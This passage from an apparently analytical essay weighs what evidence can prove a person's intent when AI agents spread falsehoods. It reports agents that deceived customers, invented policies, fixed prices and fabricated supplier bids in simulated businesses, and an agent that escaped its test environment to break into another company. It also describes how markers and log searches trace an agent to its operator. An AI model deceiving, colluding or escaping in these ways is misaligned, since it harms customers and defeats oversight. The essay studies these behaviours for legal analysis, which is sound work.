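| 1, 1, 2, 12 | 4 | 9, 9, 4, 64 | √(86 ÷ 4) = 4.64 | 4.64 ÷ 4 = 1.16 |

Li treated accounts below 0.5, which count as regular, as autonomous, and accounts above 1.0, which count as irregular, as human-influenced. Only 9,838 of the 55,932 accounts had posted the necessary five times. Li classed 15.3 per cent of those as autonomous, 54.8 per cent as human-influenced and 29.9 per cent as in between.

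Shambaugh cited a Tsinghua estimate that people pretending to be bots produced 54 per cent of Moltbook's activity. The estimate seems to come from this study, but Li's figure is a share of the accounts that posted at least five times, not of all activity, and it also includes people who prompted a real agent.

Uneven timing also has causes other than human intervention. *Autoreflection* (2026) accepts that clockwork posting is strong evidence of automation, but notes that an agent may post off schedule because somebody mentioned it, a failed request was retried, or its owner shut the laptop. An agent may also wake on time and post nothing, which alone can change its classification. If an agent wakes every four hours and has a fixed probability *p* of posting each time, the coefficient of variation of the gaps between its posts is √(1 − *p*). An agent that posts half the time scores about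 0.71, which puts it in the middle group. Even without human intervention, it would have to post on more than three-quarters of its wake-ups to be classified as autonomous.

### The shutdown test

Li could not check the timing classes directly, having no accounts that were known to be human-prompted or known to be left alone. Li instead used a security breach, during which Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours and came back with every agent's login reset. Among the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. Li concluded that the classes reflected a real difference, reasoning that agents with attentive humans came back first.

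The early returns are weak evidence that owners were writing the posts. Every agent needed a person to log it in again, so an early return shows only that the owner was paying attention. The paper also gives the opposite account, in which scheduled agents resumed before human operators re-engaged, and it reports a 47.9 per cent autonomous rate for the days after the restart.

The shutdown could also have distorted the classes it was supposed to test. Suppose an agent posted every four hours before and after the outage, leaving one gap of 48 hours. With nine normal gaps and the long one, its coefficient is 1.57, well within the human-influenced range. Li's procedure drops gaps shorter than a second, but unless it also drops the outage, perfectly regular agents like this one will be classed as human-influenced. Li wrote the paper in under three weeks with a lot of help from AI tools and warns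 that errors may remain. The times it gives for the breach and the restart are in fact nearly 68 hours apart.

Li also compared the timing classes with other possible signs of human involvement, such as promotional language, phrases suggesting an assigned task, and owners whose X accounts looked disposable. None of these was significantly associated with timing, though some clusters of repetitive spam came entirely from irregular accounts. Li takes this to mean that the signals capture different aspects of human involvement, but it could also mean that some of them capture very little.

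The uncertainty affects the study's best-known conclusion, that humans were probably behind most of the viral content. Li traced Moltbook's religion to an account with irregular timing. *Agents in the Wild*, a study of 27,269 agents over nine days, describes the agents as developing organised religion there spontaneously. The prompts behind the first post would settle the question, but they are not public.

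### Punctual bots with human purposes

The strongest evidence of human involvement on Moltbook was in the comments, which Li's timing classes left out. Four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, about 32 per cent of the total in the first part of the study. When more than one of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Nearly all of this activity took place on 5 February. Li concludes that one person controlled all four accounts, but acknowledges that their comments were more varied than usual, which counts against a single operator.

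In the timing classes, machine-like regularity is a sign that no human was involved, but in the comments it is a sign that a human wrote a script. Both inferences can be right, because a person can steer an account by typing prompts at irregular times or by setting up a schedule and leaving it to run, and timing can only detect the first.

If the supplement firm's manager told a bot to post the invented trial every four hours and then went on holiday, the account would score close to zero and Li's method would classify it as autonomous. If a more careful manager kept stepping in to correct the agent's errors, the account would look human-influenced. Li says the method detects influence, and other means must establish the intent behind it.

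### Marking what an agent reads

Correctly classifying an account by its timing does not identify the person who runs it, and registration details may not either. Moltbook linked each agent to an owner's X account, but 31 per cent of those accounts had no followers, which suggests that people had created many of them specifically to register agents.

The provider of the agent's model often has better records, since it knows which account made each request. But it can't see what the agent does elsewhere, and the victim can't see the provider's records. *Who Owns This Agent?* describes an OpenAI agent that escaped its test environment in 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected the attack, and OpenAI separately noticed strange activity in one of its evaluations. The source became clear only when the two investigations connected.

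The paper proposes a faster way to make that connection:

1. An authorised body, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, places distinctive content where the agent will read it, for instance in a reply to one of its messages.
2. The body records when the agent read it.
3. It asks each provider to search its logs for that content within a short period around that time.
4. A provider that finds a match looks up the account. It can then warn or suspend the customer, or respond to a legal demand.

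The simplest marker is an exact string, such as a made-up reference number. When operators did nothing to filter what their agents read, the researchers recovered every code they had planted in conversations and in the server responses of a hacking exercise. The other kind of marker relies on meaning. The authority secretly picks several ordinary features, such as a caller's mood and the topic of the call, and works them into the exchange. Many sessions will contain any one of these features, but few will contain all of them in the same few minutes.

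In the main tests of this second kind, the researchers planted five features each time and trained software to look for them:

| What the agent was doing | Features needed for a match | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Holding conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% |

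The last false-match rate is approximate because the researchers had only 150 unmarked sessions to test. Requiring all five features on web pages cut false matches to 2.0 per cent but also reduced the share of marked pages detected to 86.3 per cent. Detection was worse, in some tests much worse, when the researchers simulated operators trying to avoid it.

The search covers everyone who was using the service at the time, so even a false-match rate of 1.5 per cent can produce many false matches. Among 1,000 conversations, about 15 innocent ones would match along with the right one, and a match picked at random would have only a one in sixteen chance of being correct. The proposal therefore has providers produce a ranked list for people to review. A second marked message with different features should eliminate most of the innocent accounts, unless something about their normal business makes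 them match every time.

The method also works only while the agent is still active and reading, and only if the agent uses a model hosted by a company that keeps logs. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Chinese influence effort with hundreds of staff that relied partly on models running on its own machines, and no provider would have logs from those models. The contractor's bots in the supplement example may not use a model at all, because a simple script can repost content.

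Searching everyone's sessions to find one account also raises legal questions. *Who Owns This Agent?* says that providers should accept requests only from authorised parties, keep an auditable record of them, and have someone review each match before acting on it. The provider would run the search itself, so the requesting body would not see unrelated conversations. If the Stored Communications Act covers prompts, as Pfefferkorn argues, American police would normally need at least a subpoena for the account holder's name and a warrant for the contents of the session. Defence lawyers could also compare the search to a keyword warrant, in which police ask a search engine who looked up a phrase. They have challenged those warrants as searches of every user at once.

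A correct match identifies an account, not its owner's intent, but it does tell investigators which prompt log to ask for.

### Linking accounts that act together

A bot that only reposts content may leave no prompts, but it rarely works alone. *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) explains that researchers look for coordination by assuming that genuine users differ from one another. They record which accounts took which actions, such as sharing a particular link, and connect accounts that have unusually many actions in common.

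Suppose 1,000 news links are circulating one week and two accounts each share 20 of them. If they chose at random, they would have 0.4 links in common on average, so 15 in common would stand out. But two members of the same political party might easily post 15 of the same links, so investigators also need other evidence, such as when the posts were made or the accounts were created.

Bot networks used to give themselves away by posting the same text many times, but *TeleTwin* (2026) notes that language models now make such surface signals easy to avoid. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) says that every covert influence network it described had used generative AI in some way. Meta says it can still find these networks from behaviour, technical indicators and the links between accounts. That may be true, but the report would not include any networks that escaped detection.

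One of those networks closely resembles the contractor in the supplement example. It originated in Israel, and Meta removed 215 Facebook and 1,044 Instagram accounts. Some posed as local news outlets or activists. Clusters of automated accounts used an AI company's service to write relevant comments under these accounts' posts, so that the posts would look popular and reach more people. The operators called this "Mother-Child". Meta believes the network worked for several paying clients, but does not name them or say what they knew about the methods.

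OpenAI linked accounts in a similar way in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). Some X accounts posted text that ChatGPT had written, while others falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. The second group repeatedly amplified the first group's posts, and accounts from both groups quoted the same stranger's post within a few hours of each other. All the accounts that quoted it were created in late 2025 and had few or no followers. This is reasonable evidence of coordination, although OpenAI was the target of the false claims and had a stake in the conclusion. One ChatGPT user called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated commenters, which helps to show that the user knew what they were for. OpenAI could not establish which institution the operators worked for.

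### Two influence operations seen from the provider's side

In February 2026 OpenAI reported on a group of ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network with a large Telegram following. One user generated seven tweets from a single prompt, and six different X accounts posted six of them. None of the X accounts had a declared connection to Rybar.

The matching text shows that the tweets had a common source, but it does not show that one person ran all six accounts. Their owners may have been Rybar staff, paid partners or sympathisers who took ready-made text. OpenAI could not confirm how the tweets reached the accounts. The tweets' view counts ranged from 57 to more than 150,000, and OpenAI thinks the difference came mainly from the accounts' follower numbers. The reposters therefore largely determined how far the text spread, but the prompts do not show what the reposters knew.

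The user's own prompts are more revealing. They included a list of services for unnamed clients, such as running social media accounts and a network of amplifiers, and a proposal for what appeared to be an election interference team in Africa. The most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. The prompts are good evidence of what the user, or the user's employer, was trying to sell. OpenAI found no activity on the ground matching the plans. A reposter who knew a tweet was false and meant to deceive people with it could be liable in some settings, as Lorenzo was, but proving this would take separate evidence about the reposter.

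The second operation centred on the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel that ranked countries by "sovereignty" and favoured Russia. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes operators who wrote their prompts in Russian, generated posts for five platforms, and told ChatGPT to hide linguistic clues that they were Russian. OpenAI passed information to Meta, which then removed 24 accounts and pages promoting the institute, some of which featured AI-generated photos and videos of analysts who did not exist.

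The instruction to hide the clues is strong evidence that the operators meant to mislead readers about who was speaking. It is weaker evidence about the institute's other deceptions. OpenAI found that 34 of the 36 articles it checked on the website were copies of other people's work, some under the wrong author's name. ChatGPT had not written the website's articles, so the prompts don't show who copied them. A few real people in Israel may also have represented the institute at conferences and when submitting articles. OpenAI says it cannot determine how they were connected to the operators. They may have taken part in the deception or been fooled by it.

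### Why investigators usually judge behaviour

Meta removes these networks for "coordinated inauthentic behaviour", meaning that accounts work together under false identities to mislead people about who is behind them. It applies the rule whatever the accounts post, and their posts are often true. For example, a network that targeted Armenia's June 2026 election repeatedly promoted genuine news articles that suited its aims.

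This approach is practical for a platform. Meta can see that accounts share technical features or act together, but it usually has no access to the operators' instructions to their staff. Meta also avoids having to decide which political claims are false. Because it removes accounts rather than punishing people, it doesn't need to prove anyone's state of mind to a court.

The rule still takes some account of intent. People who create a thousand fictitious activists almost always do so deliberately, so the false identities are evidence that somebody wanted to mislead readers about who was speaking, but not that this person knew a particular claim was false.

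It may also be hard to say which person was responsible. Meta says that scam operations increasingly resemble supply chains, in which one group creates accounts and another uses them. Each group can then claim not to know what the others were doing. Genuine users can get caught up in a network too. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* reports that the platform identified 200,000 accounts, and that about 200 of them posted against AI data centres and amplified similar posts by real Americans. Those Americans presumably meant what they wrote and did not know who was promoting it. An investigator who only counted reposts could mistake them for part of the operation.

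Governments can go further than platforms because they can get court orders. In July 2024, according to the US Justice Department's *Justice Department Leads Efforts Among Federal, International, and Private Sector Partners* (2024), American authorities seized two domain names and searched 968 social media accounts that Russian actors had used for an AI-assisted bot farm. Such searches can turn up private messages, which are much better evidence of intent than public posts. But the searches are slow, and an operator in another country may never appear in court.

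## Experiments on delegation, approval and uninstructed deception

Investigators who have found the operator and obtained the prompts, approvals and posts still have to work out what these records show about anyone's state of mind. Experiments published in 2025 and 2026 give reasons not to assume that a manager whose prompt contains nothing dishonest wanted nothing dishonest, that an employee who approved a post knew what it claimed, or that a false post exists because somebody asked for one.

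### Cheating without giving the order

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports thirteen experiments on whether people cheat more when a machine does it for them. More than 8,000 people took part, according to the Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty*.

The basic task is a standard test of honesty. Participants watched ten die rolls in private, reported each result, and earned one US cent for each point they reported. An honest person would earn about 35 cents, and someone who always reported a six would earn 60.

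In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people to four groups. One group reported the rolls themselves. The other three had a machine report for them, and each instructed it differently. One wrote a rule for each possible roll. Another trained the machine by choosing one of three sets of example reports, which were accurate, sometimes inflated or always six. The last group set a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

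| How people reported | What they had to specify | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| In person | Each number | About 95% |
| Machine following rules | Which number to report for each roll | About 75% |
| Machine trained on examples | Which set of reports to imitate | About 50% |
| Machine given a goal | How far to favour profit over accuracy | About 15% |

In a second study of 801 people, those in the machine groups could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were nearly the same as in the table.

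The researchers had predicted that people would be less honest with the examples and the dial, which leave the machine to work out how to cheat. They had not expected honesty to drop among people who wrote rules as well. They suggest that people avoid cheating partly because they don't want to see themselves as dishonest, and that a vague goal lets them profit without explicitly telling the machine to lie.

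An investigator would search for those words. Participants were assigned at random, so the groups should have been similar. About 25 in 100 people cheated when they had to write rules, compared with about 85 in 100 when they had a dial. If everyone who would write a dishonest rule would also use the dial to cheat, then about 60 in 100 would accept money for false reports but would not put the lie into words. A search for explicit orders would then find fewer than a third of the people willing to cheat, so a prompt without such orders is weak evidence of honesty.

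How incriminating a vague goal is depends on whether the person who set it believed there was an honest way to meet it. In the die-roll task, misreporting is the only way to raise the profit, so choosing profit over accuracy comes close to ordering a lie. The supplement manager's request for "the strongest evidence", however, could be met honestly if real trials existed.

Writing an instruction seems to restrain people much more than turning a dial. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in their own words for both a human and a machine agent. By the writers' own account, about 25 per cent of the instructions asked for some cheating, roughly the same share as with the rules. The study found no evidence that people asked machines for more cheating than they asked of humans. The manager's one-line instruction falls somewhere between a written prompt and a dial, because it is a sentence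 but specifies only a result.

Outside readers judged the same instructions more harshly, classing 40 per cent as dishonest. Most of the difference came from requests for a little cheating, which readers saw in 25 per cent of the instructions and writers admitted in 10 per cent. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes one participant who told the agent to do the right thing, then added, "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad". Most readers would notice that hint, but in other cases they may have seen hints the writers did not intend, and jurors reading the manager's prompt could make the same mistake.

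### Agents that rarely refuse

The researchers then gave these instructions to 975 other people, who acted as human agents and earned more if they complied. The human agents carried out about 25 to 40 per cent of the orders to cheat fully. The models carried out about 95 per cent of such orders in the die-roll task and about 60 per cent in a second task, where participants had to declare their earnings for a tax that went to the Red Cross. The difference remained when the researchers gave the models orders written for people and gave people the orders written for models.

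If an agent almost always complies, investigators should therefore treat the lack of objections in its log as almost no evidence that its instructions were honest. If nobody in a human marketing team objected, that is some evidence that nobody received a dishonest order, because a manager who wants staff to invent a clinical trial has to find people who will go along with it, and anyone who refuses is a potential witness.

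The models in these experiments, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, are now old. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested eighteen models, most of them newer, as customer-service agents. When instructed to deny customers something they were owed and give a false explanation, thirteen models did so in more than 80 per cent of conversations. GPT-5.5 never did, and Claude Opus 4.8 did once.

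Refusals are therefore more informative than they used to be, at least with some models. If one model refuses an order and the operator then gives the same order to another model, which accepts, the sequence is much better evidence of intent than either prompt alone. Changing models for some other reason would not be such strong evidence.

Köbis and colleagues also tested warnings, such as a general reminder that dishonesty violates principles of fairness and integrity. They placed each warning either in the standing instructions or at the end of the user's message. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, added to the user's message, worked best. For the supplement firm, the instruction "never cite a trial you cannot link to" would be better evidence of sincerity than a line about integrity in the configuration file, because it forbids the particular falsehood and would deprive the firm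 of the claim if no trial exists. Omitting such an instruction would suggest carelessness at most, unless the manager knew that the agent needed it.

### What a click proves

Programming agents provide the best data on approval, because they ask permission for many separate actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* warned of "approval fatigue", in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying attention. At the time, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approved 93 per cent of permission requests, according to an Anthropic figure reported by the newsletter Resilient Cyber. By August 2026 the figure was 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

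A high approval rate alone does not show carelessness, because most of the requests were probably harmless. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after fifty or more requests.

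Anthropic published the result to support replacing most permission requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that people review badly. The testers may also have cared less about a practice environment than they would about their own code. But knowing they are being evaluated would normally make people more careful, and the gap is large enough that moderate changes to the design would probably not reverse it.

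Testers who had no reason to want the dangerous command to run approved it 86.4 per cent of the time. Someone who knew what it did and wanted it to run would presumably approve it every time, so an approval is only about 1.16 times as likely from such a person as from a tester (1 ÷ 0.864). An approval proves that a person, or at least an account, authorised the action, but it is almost no evidence of what that person knew or intended.

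Even experts looking carefully tend to follow a machine's suggestion, which is called automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20 per cent of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figures were about 82 and 46 per cent.

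The supplement employee who took the checking agent's pass as a sign that the posts were sound is in a similar position. The employee's explanation is believable because radiologists made comparable errors with the image in front of them. The employee's task was also harder in one respect than that of Anthropic's testers, because an invented trial looks real until somebody searches for it, while a dangerous command usually looks dangerous.

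### Forty posts and one click

The time between opening a batch and approving it may be more useful evidence than the approval itself. If the forty posts average 60 words each, reading all 2,400 words takes about ten minutes at 240 words a minute. An approval after twenty seconds proves that the employee did not read most of them, which helps the employee against a charge of knowing what the posts said but supports a charge of recklessness. An approval after fifteen minutes shows only that the employee had time to read them.

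Approval fatigue makes it harder to prove both elements of recklessness: awareness of the risk and a gross departure from proper conduct. People who approve out of habit may not be thinking about the risk when they click. When about 86 per cent of paid testers approve a dangerous command, it is difficult to argue that one employee's failure to notice a false citation was a gross departure from normal conduct. A prosecutor could answer that publishing health claims calls for more care than running a command in a practice environment, and that common behaviour can still be unreasonable.

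An employee may also know of the risk before clicking "approve". Suppose a customer complained last month about an invented trial, and the employee removed the post but went back to approving forty at a time in twenty seconds. The employee then knew that the system invented trials and that nobody was reading the posts. Habit would explain each later click but not the decision to keep approving posts that way, so habitual approval might amount to recklessness in this case. Even this might not be enough for the senator's defamation claim, because the *St. Amant* test concerns serious doubts about the statement that defamed her, and a complaint about a trial is not a reason to doubt an accusation of bribery.

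The person who designed the approval step may be more exposed to liability than the person who clicked. If the manager chose batches of forty, knew that the employee had less than a minute for each batch and kept the step so that the firm could point to it later, the employee's approval would resemble the uninformed lawyer's opinion in *Global-Tech*. As with a weak checking agent, the comparison holds only if evidence shows that the manager kept the step for that purpose.

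Users can also turn off the requests. Anthropic reported that 62 per cent of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands. Letting an agent publish without asking is a single deliberate act with a date, so it is easier to interpret than hundreds of reflexive clicks. But many people make similar choices for convenience, so the decision would be incriminating only alongside other evidence, such as a warning the user received the day before.

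Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, including 800 that testers had approved. The testers caught six that the check missed. The check looks for destructive or irreversible actions and for data leaving the user's systems, so the result does not show that it would detect an invented trial. If publishers adopt similar checks for false claims, fewer falsehoods may reach the public, but a court will have no approving employee whose knowledge it can examine.

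### Falsehoods as a by-product of selling

An investigator might start from the false post, rather than from people's clicks and prompts, and reason that an agent would not have made it up unless somebody wanted it to. El and Zou tested one way this reasoning can fail.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts from real product descriptions, candidate biographies and news articles. Another model simulated an audience of twenty people who chose between competing versions. El and Zou then trained the two writing models on the winning versions using two methods, one of which also taught them to predict the audience's comments. They prompted the writing models to stay truthful, then used a separate model, whose accuracy they checked against human judgements, to look for false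 claims.

| Type of falsehood | Model | Before training | After training (range across the two methods) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.27–1.43% |
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41–2.60% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97–7.23% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97–4.79% |
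| Disinformation in social media posts | Llama | 7.78% | 5.53–6.64% |

The paper's 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation is for Qwen on social media, where the rate rose from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent. Llama's social media posts became more accurate. Other increases were modest, though the direction was fairly consistent. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, a material the product description did not mention.

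The starting rates matter more for proving intent than the increases do. If 2.28 per cent of a model's pitches misrepresent the product even when the prompt asks for the truth, and errors are independent, a batch of forty already has about a 60 per cent chance of containing at least one false pitch. After training, the rate is 2.60 per cent and the chance is about 65 per cent.

El and Zou also showed people pairs of product descriptions, one from the original Llama model and one from the trained model. People preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 per cent. An operator could therefore have an ordinary commercial reason to train a model in this way. A goal of higher sales would not by itself be evidence that the operator wanted false claims, but it would be if the operator measured the false claims, saw them rise with sales and continued training.

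### The vending-machine agents

In the best-known experiment on uninstructed business misconduct, AI agents misrepresented defects, made up company policies and coordinated prices. The trade publication Forkast describes it as a May 2026 study from New York University's Program on Corporate Compliance and Enforcement, but the original appears to be *Robber Bots* (2026), a working paper by Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models in business settings. Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026) had reported the same findings in April.

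Twenty commercial models each ran a simulated vending-machine business for a year, starting with $500 and some stock. They were instructed to maximise profit, with no instruction to cheat and no rule against it. Some agents operated alone, while others shared a market with three rivals they could email. Agents refused refunds by calling defects normal variation, or cited policies that did not exist. Three agents formed a price-fixing group called the Bay Street Triumvirate, then quarrelled when one undercut the others.

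Soltes told the Harvard Gazette that this misconduct "was not an accident" and that the agents did it deliberately to raise profits. Soltes also said that the reasoning logs can sometimes resemble mens rea. Prosecutors should be cautious about both remarks. Even if a log contains a plan to refuse refunds dishonestly, it records what the agent generated, and the people who set up the experiment had not asked for the plan.

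A later count suggests that clear plans are uncommon. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, analysed 2,583 emails between agents in twenty runs of the shared market. The lead author is not the Li who studied Moltbook, but Petersson is a co-author. The researchers classed 12.6 per cent of the emails as false, manipulative, collusive or threatening, using a model as the main judge and computer checks against the simulation's records. About 65 per cent of those emails contained a false statement of fact.

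The researchers could read a summary of the agent's reasoning for 218 of the emails they had flagged. In 33 cases, the summary confirmed a misleading or collusive purpose. None of the 131 false factual claims among the 218 had such confirmation. For 69 other emails that had seemed innocent, the summaries showed knowing misrepresentation. These counts of confirmed intent are minimums, because agents can leave things out of their reasoning and the researchers saw only summaries.

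Much of the false information looks more like carelessness than fraud, as far as those words apply to a program. The agent could have checked all 137 false claims about payments with its banking tool, and it made 73 per cent of them within a simulated day after looking at the account. Of the emails containing a claim that a tool could check, only about one in five came immediately after a relevant check. The supplement agent that searched, found no trial and then cited one would fit the same pattern.

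If an agent had recently received a misleading or otherwise improper email from a rival, the odds that its reply was also improper were 1.65 times as high. This association does not prove that one email caused the other, but it is a reason not to assume that a false message in a pipeline with several firms' agents reflects only the instructions of the firm that sent it.

The rate also varied by model, from 3.5 to 38.1 per cent of its emails. In a sample of fifty emails, the researchers' main judge model flagged only 57 per cent of those that one of the researchers had identified as improper. Judge models from two other families gave overall rates of 10.4 and 11.5 per cent, so the total does not depend heavily on the choice of judge.

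### Separating a lie from an error

Li and colleagues could often establish that a statement was false, but not whether the agent had the correct information when it wrote it. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* addresses this problem with a benchmark called KnownLieBench. The model first answers a neutral question, such as whether a particular customer is entitled to a refund. The later conversation is scored only if that answer is correct, so a false denial is hard to explain as ignorance.

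The benchmark has 64 cases in which the customer is owed something. In one condition, the model has a business incentive to deny the customer's claim but no instruction to lie. In another, it is instructed to deny the claim and invent an explanation. Across all eighteen models, the average rate of false claims was about 25 per cent with the incentive alone and about 69 per cent with the instruction.

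The table shows results for four models whose customers were initially distrustful. The last column is the rate under instruction divided by the rate under incentive.

| Model | False claims with an incentive only | False claims when instructed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.4% | 87.5% | 9.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 35.9% | 87.5% | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53.1% | 85.9% | 1.6 |
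| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | None |

The ratio measures how much a false claim should raise an investigator's suspicion that somebody ordered it. The increase is small when the model often deceives without being told to. If other evidence puts the chance of a dishonest instruction at 20 per cent, or odds of 1 to 4, a false denial from an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash would raise that chance to about 70 per cent. The same denial from an agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro would raise it only to about 29 per cent.

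These ratios probably overstate the strength of the evidence in a real dispute. The instruction to lie came with a deceptive role and worked examples, and a real prompt like that would be unusually incriminating. A manager who only hinted would probably get fewer false claims, which would make the ratio smaller. Each model's rates also come from at most 64 conversations per condition, with a program playing the customer. In a dispute over a particular prompt, replaying it on the same model would be more relevant than a general benchmark.

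A person still wrote the incentive. Telling an agent to favour the company when customers claim refunds is lawful, but an operator who knows that the model responds by inventing policies could be reckless or worse. Customer complaints would be the obvious evidence that the operator knew.

### More recent models

Deception persisted when Andon Labs reran the vending simulation with newer models in the summer of 2026. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), Claude Opus 5 fabricated supplier bids while reaching a record average final balance of $11,182. Vending Times (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke eleven agreements with rivals, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi. Sol had proposed a minimum price and then sold below it.

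*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes further cases in which leading models, acting as agents in test scenarios, assisted fraud or mislabelled material. Such case studies show that a behaviour is possible, but not how often it would occur in ordinary use. A defendant could use them to rebut the claim that an agent would never deceive unless told to, but not the claim that the agent in question was told to deceive.

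### Differences between the experiments and a trial

Participants in the delegation experiments did not risk losing a job or being prosecuted, and they could expect to gain at most about 25 cents by lying. Larger rewards might tempt more people, while the threat of punishment might deter them or make them hide their requests better. The results still have some relevance to real conduct, because Köbis and colleagues cite studies in which die-roll cheating predicts fare-dodging and deceptive sales practices. They also note that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person, which their participants had no reason to consider.

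The simulated vending businesses had no human customers. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test* reports Petersson's view that human customers were the main reason an agent performed worse when it ran a real shop at Anthropic, because they created "strange scenarios". Petersson also told Vending Times that it is unclear whether the models recognise that they are in an experiment. An agent that treats the market as a game might bluff more than it would with real money, so the simulated rates cannot be used to estimate those in an actual business.

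Newer models have already made some of the figures out of date. The models Köbis and colleagues tested carried out most orders to cheat fully in both the die-roll and the tax task, but GPT-5.5 never followed an order to lie in KnownLieBench. El and Zou tested models that were small even in 2025. An expert witness would therefore need results for the model the operator used, run with the same settings and instructions.

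None of these experiments involved jurors. They measured how often groups of people or models behaved in a certain way, whereas a jury has to decide what one person knew. That 85 per cent of people cheated with a dial does not make it 85 per cent likely that a particular manager meant to deceive. The outside readers in the delegation study came closest to a jury's task, because they inferred intent from instructions someone else had written. But they had no testimony or surrounding emails, and no duty to give anyone the benefit of the doubt. Researchers could study how real juries would treat such evidence by showing mock jurors the same clean prompt, hurried approval and false post, and telling only half of them how often honest people and uninstructed models produce each one.

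## Rules that do not depend on proving intent

A customer who bought the supplement because of the invented trial lost the same amount of money whether the manager intended the lie or never foresaw it. In several areas of law, liability therefore depends on the false claim itself, or on how careful people were, regardless of intent. The Munich injunction against Google was one example. These rules cover many cases that fraud law misses, but under some of them knowledge still matters for heavier penalties.

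### Deceptive advertising

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices. Under a policy the Commission (FTC) adopted in 1983, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably, about something likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the advertiser meant to deceive. Advertisers must also have a reasonable basis for a claim before they make it, which for health claims means reliable scientific evidence. The supplement posts fail both tests, even if everyone at the firm believed in the trial.

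The FTC can therefore order the firm to stop, but getting money is harder. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that the agency could not use its usual court procedure to obtain refunds. To use the main remaining route, the FTC must show either that the firm broke a specific FTC rule or that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Civil penalties also generally depend on knowledge. Courts have issued orders against executives who merely had authority over a deceptive campaign, but have made them pay only if they knew of the deception, were recklessly indifferent to it or deliberately avoided finding out.

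Consumers cannot sue under the federal Act, but they can sue under state laws, some of which require knowledge or intent. Competitors can sue over false advertising under another federal statute, the Lanham Act, without proving intent. These laws do not cover a false political post by someone who isn't selling anything.

The FTC has also tried to hold the supplier of a writing tool responsible. In 2024 it accused Rytr, an AI writing service, of giving customers the means to deceive, because a few words of input could produce a review full of details the customer had never supplied. Rytr settled and agreed to stop selling the feature. Two commissioners dissented, and in December 2025 the FTC, by then under new leadership, set the order aside, saying it had no legal basis and burdened AI innovation.

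### Negligence and defective products

The customer can sue a careless firm under negligence law, which Ayres and Balkin favour for AI because it judges conduct by an objective standard. The customer must show that the firm owed a duty of care and that its breach of that duty caused a loss. Many American courts do not allow ordinary negligence claims between strangers for purely financial losses, such as the price of a bottle of pills. A claim of negligent misrepresentation sometimes avoids this limit. In California, such a claim covers a business that states something as fact without reasonable grounds for believing it and intends customers to rely on it.

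*Acting with AI* illustrates the duty to check with *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The judge faulted them for abandoning their role as gatekeepers, which is carelessness of the kind the supplement employee showed. The judge also faulted them for continuing to defend the decisions after others had questioned whether they existed, which comes much closer to knowledge.

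Claimants must normally also show that the harm was foreseeable, but nobody can predict which falsehood a model will produce. Some scholars answer that it is enough to foresee that models make things up. Yao accepts that this kind of foreseeability can establish a duty of care but argues that it does not determine how a court should divide the blame between an operator and a provider.

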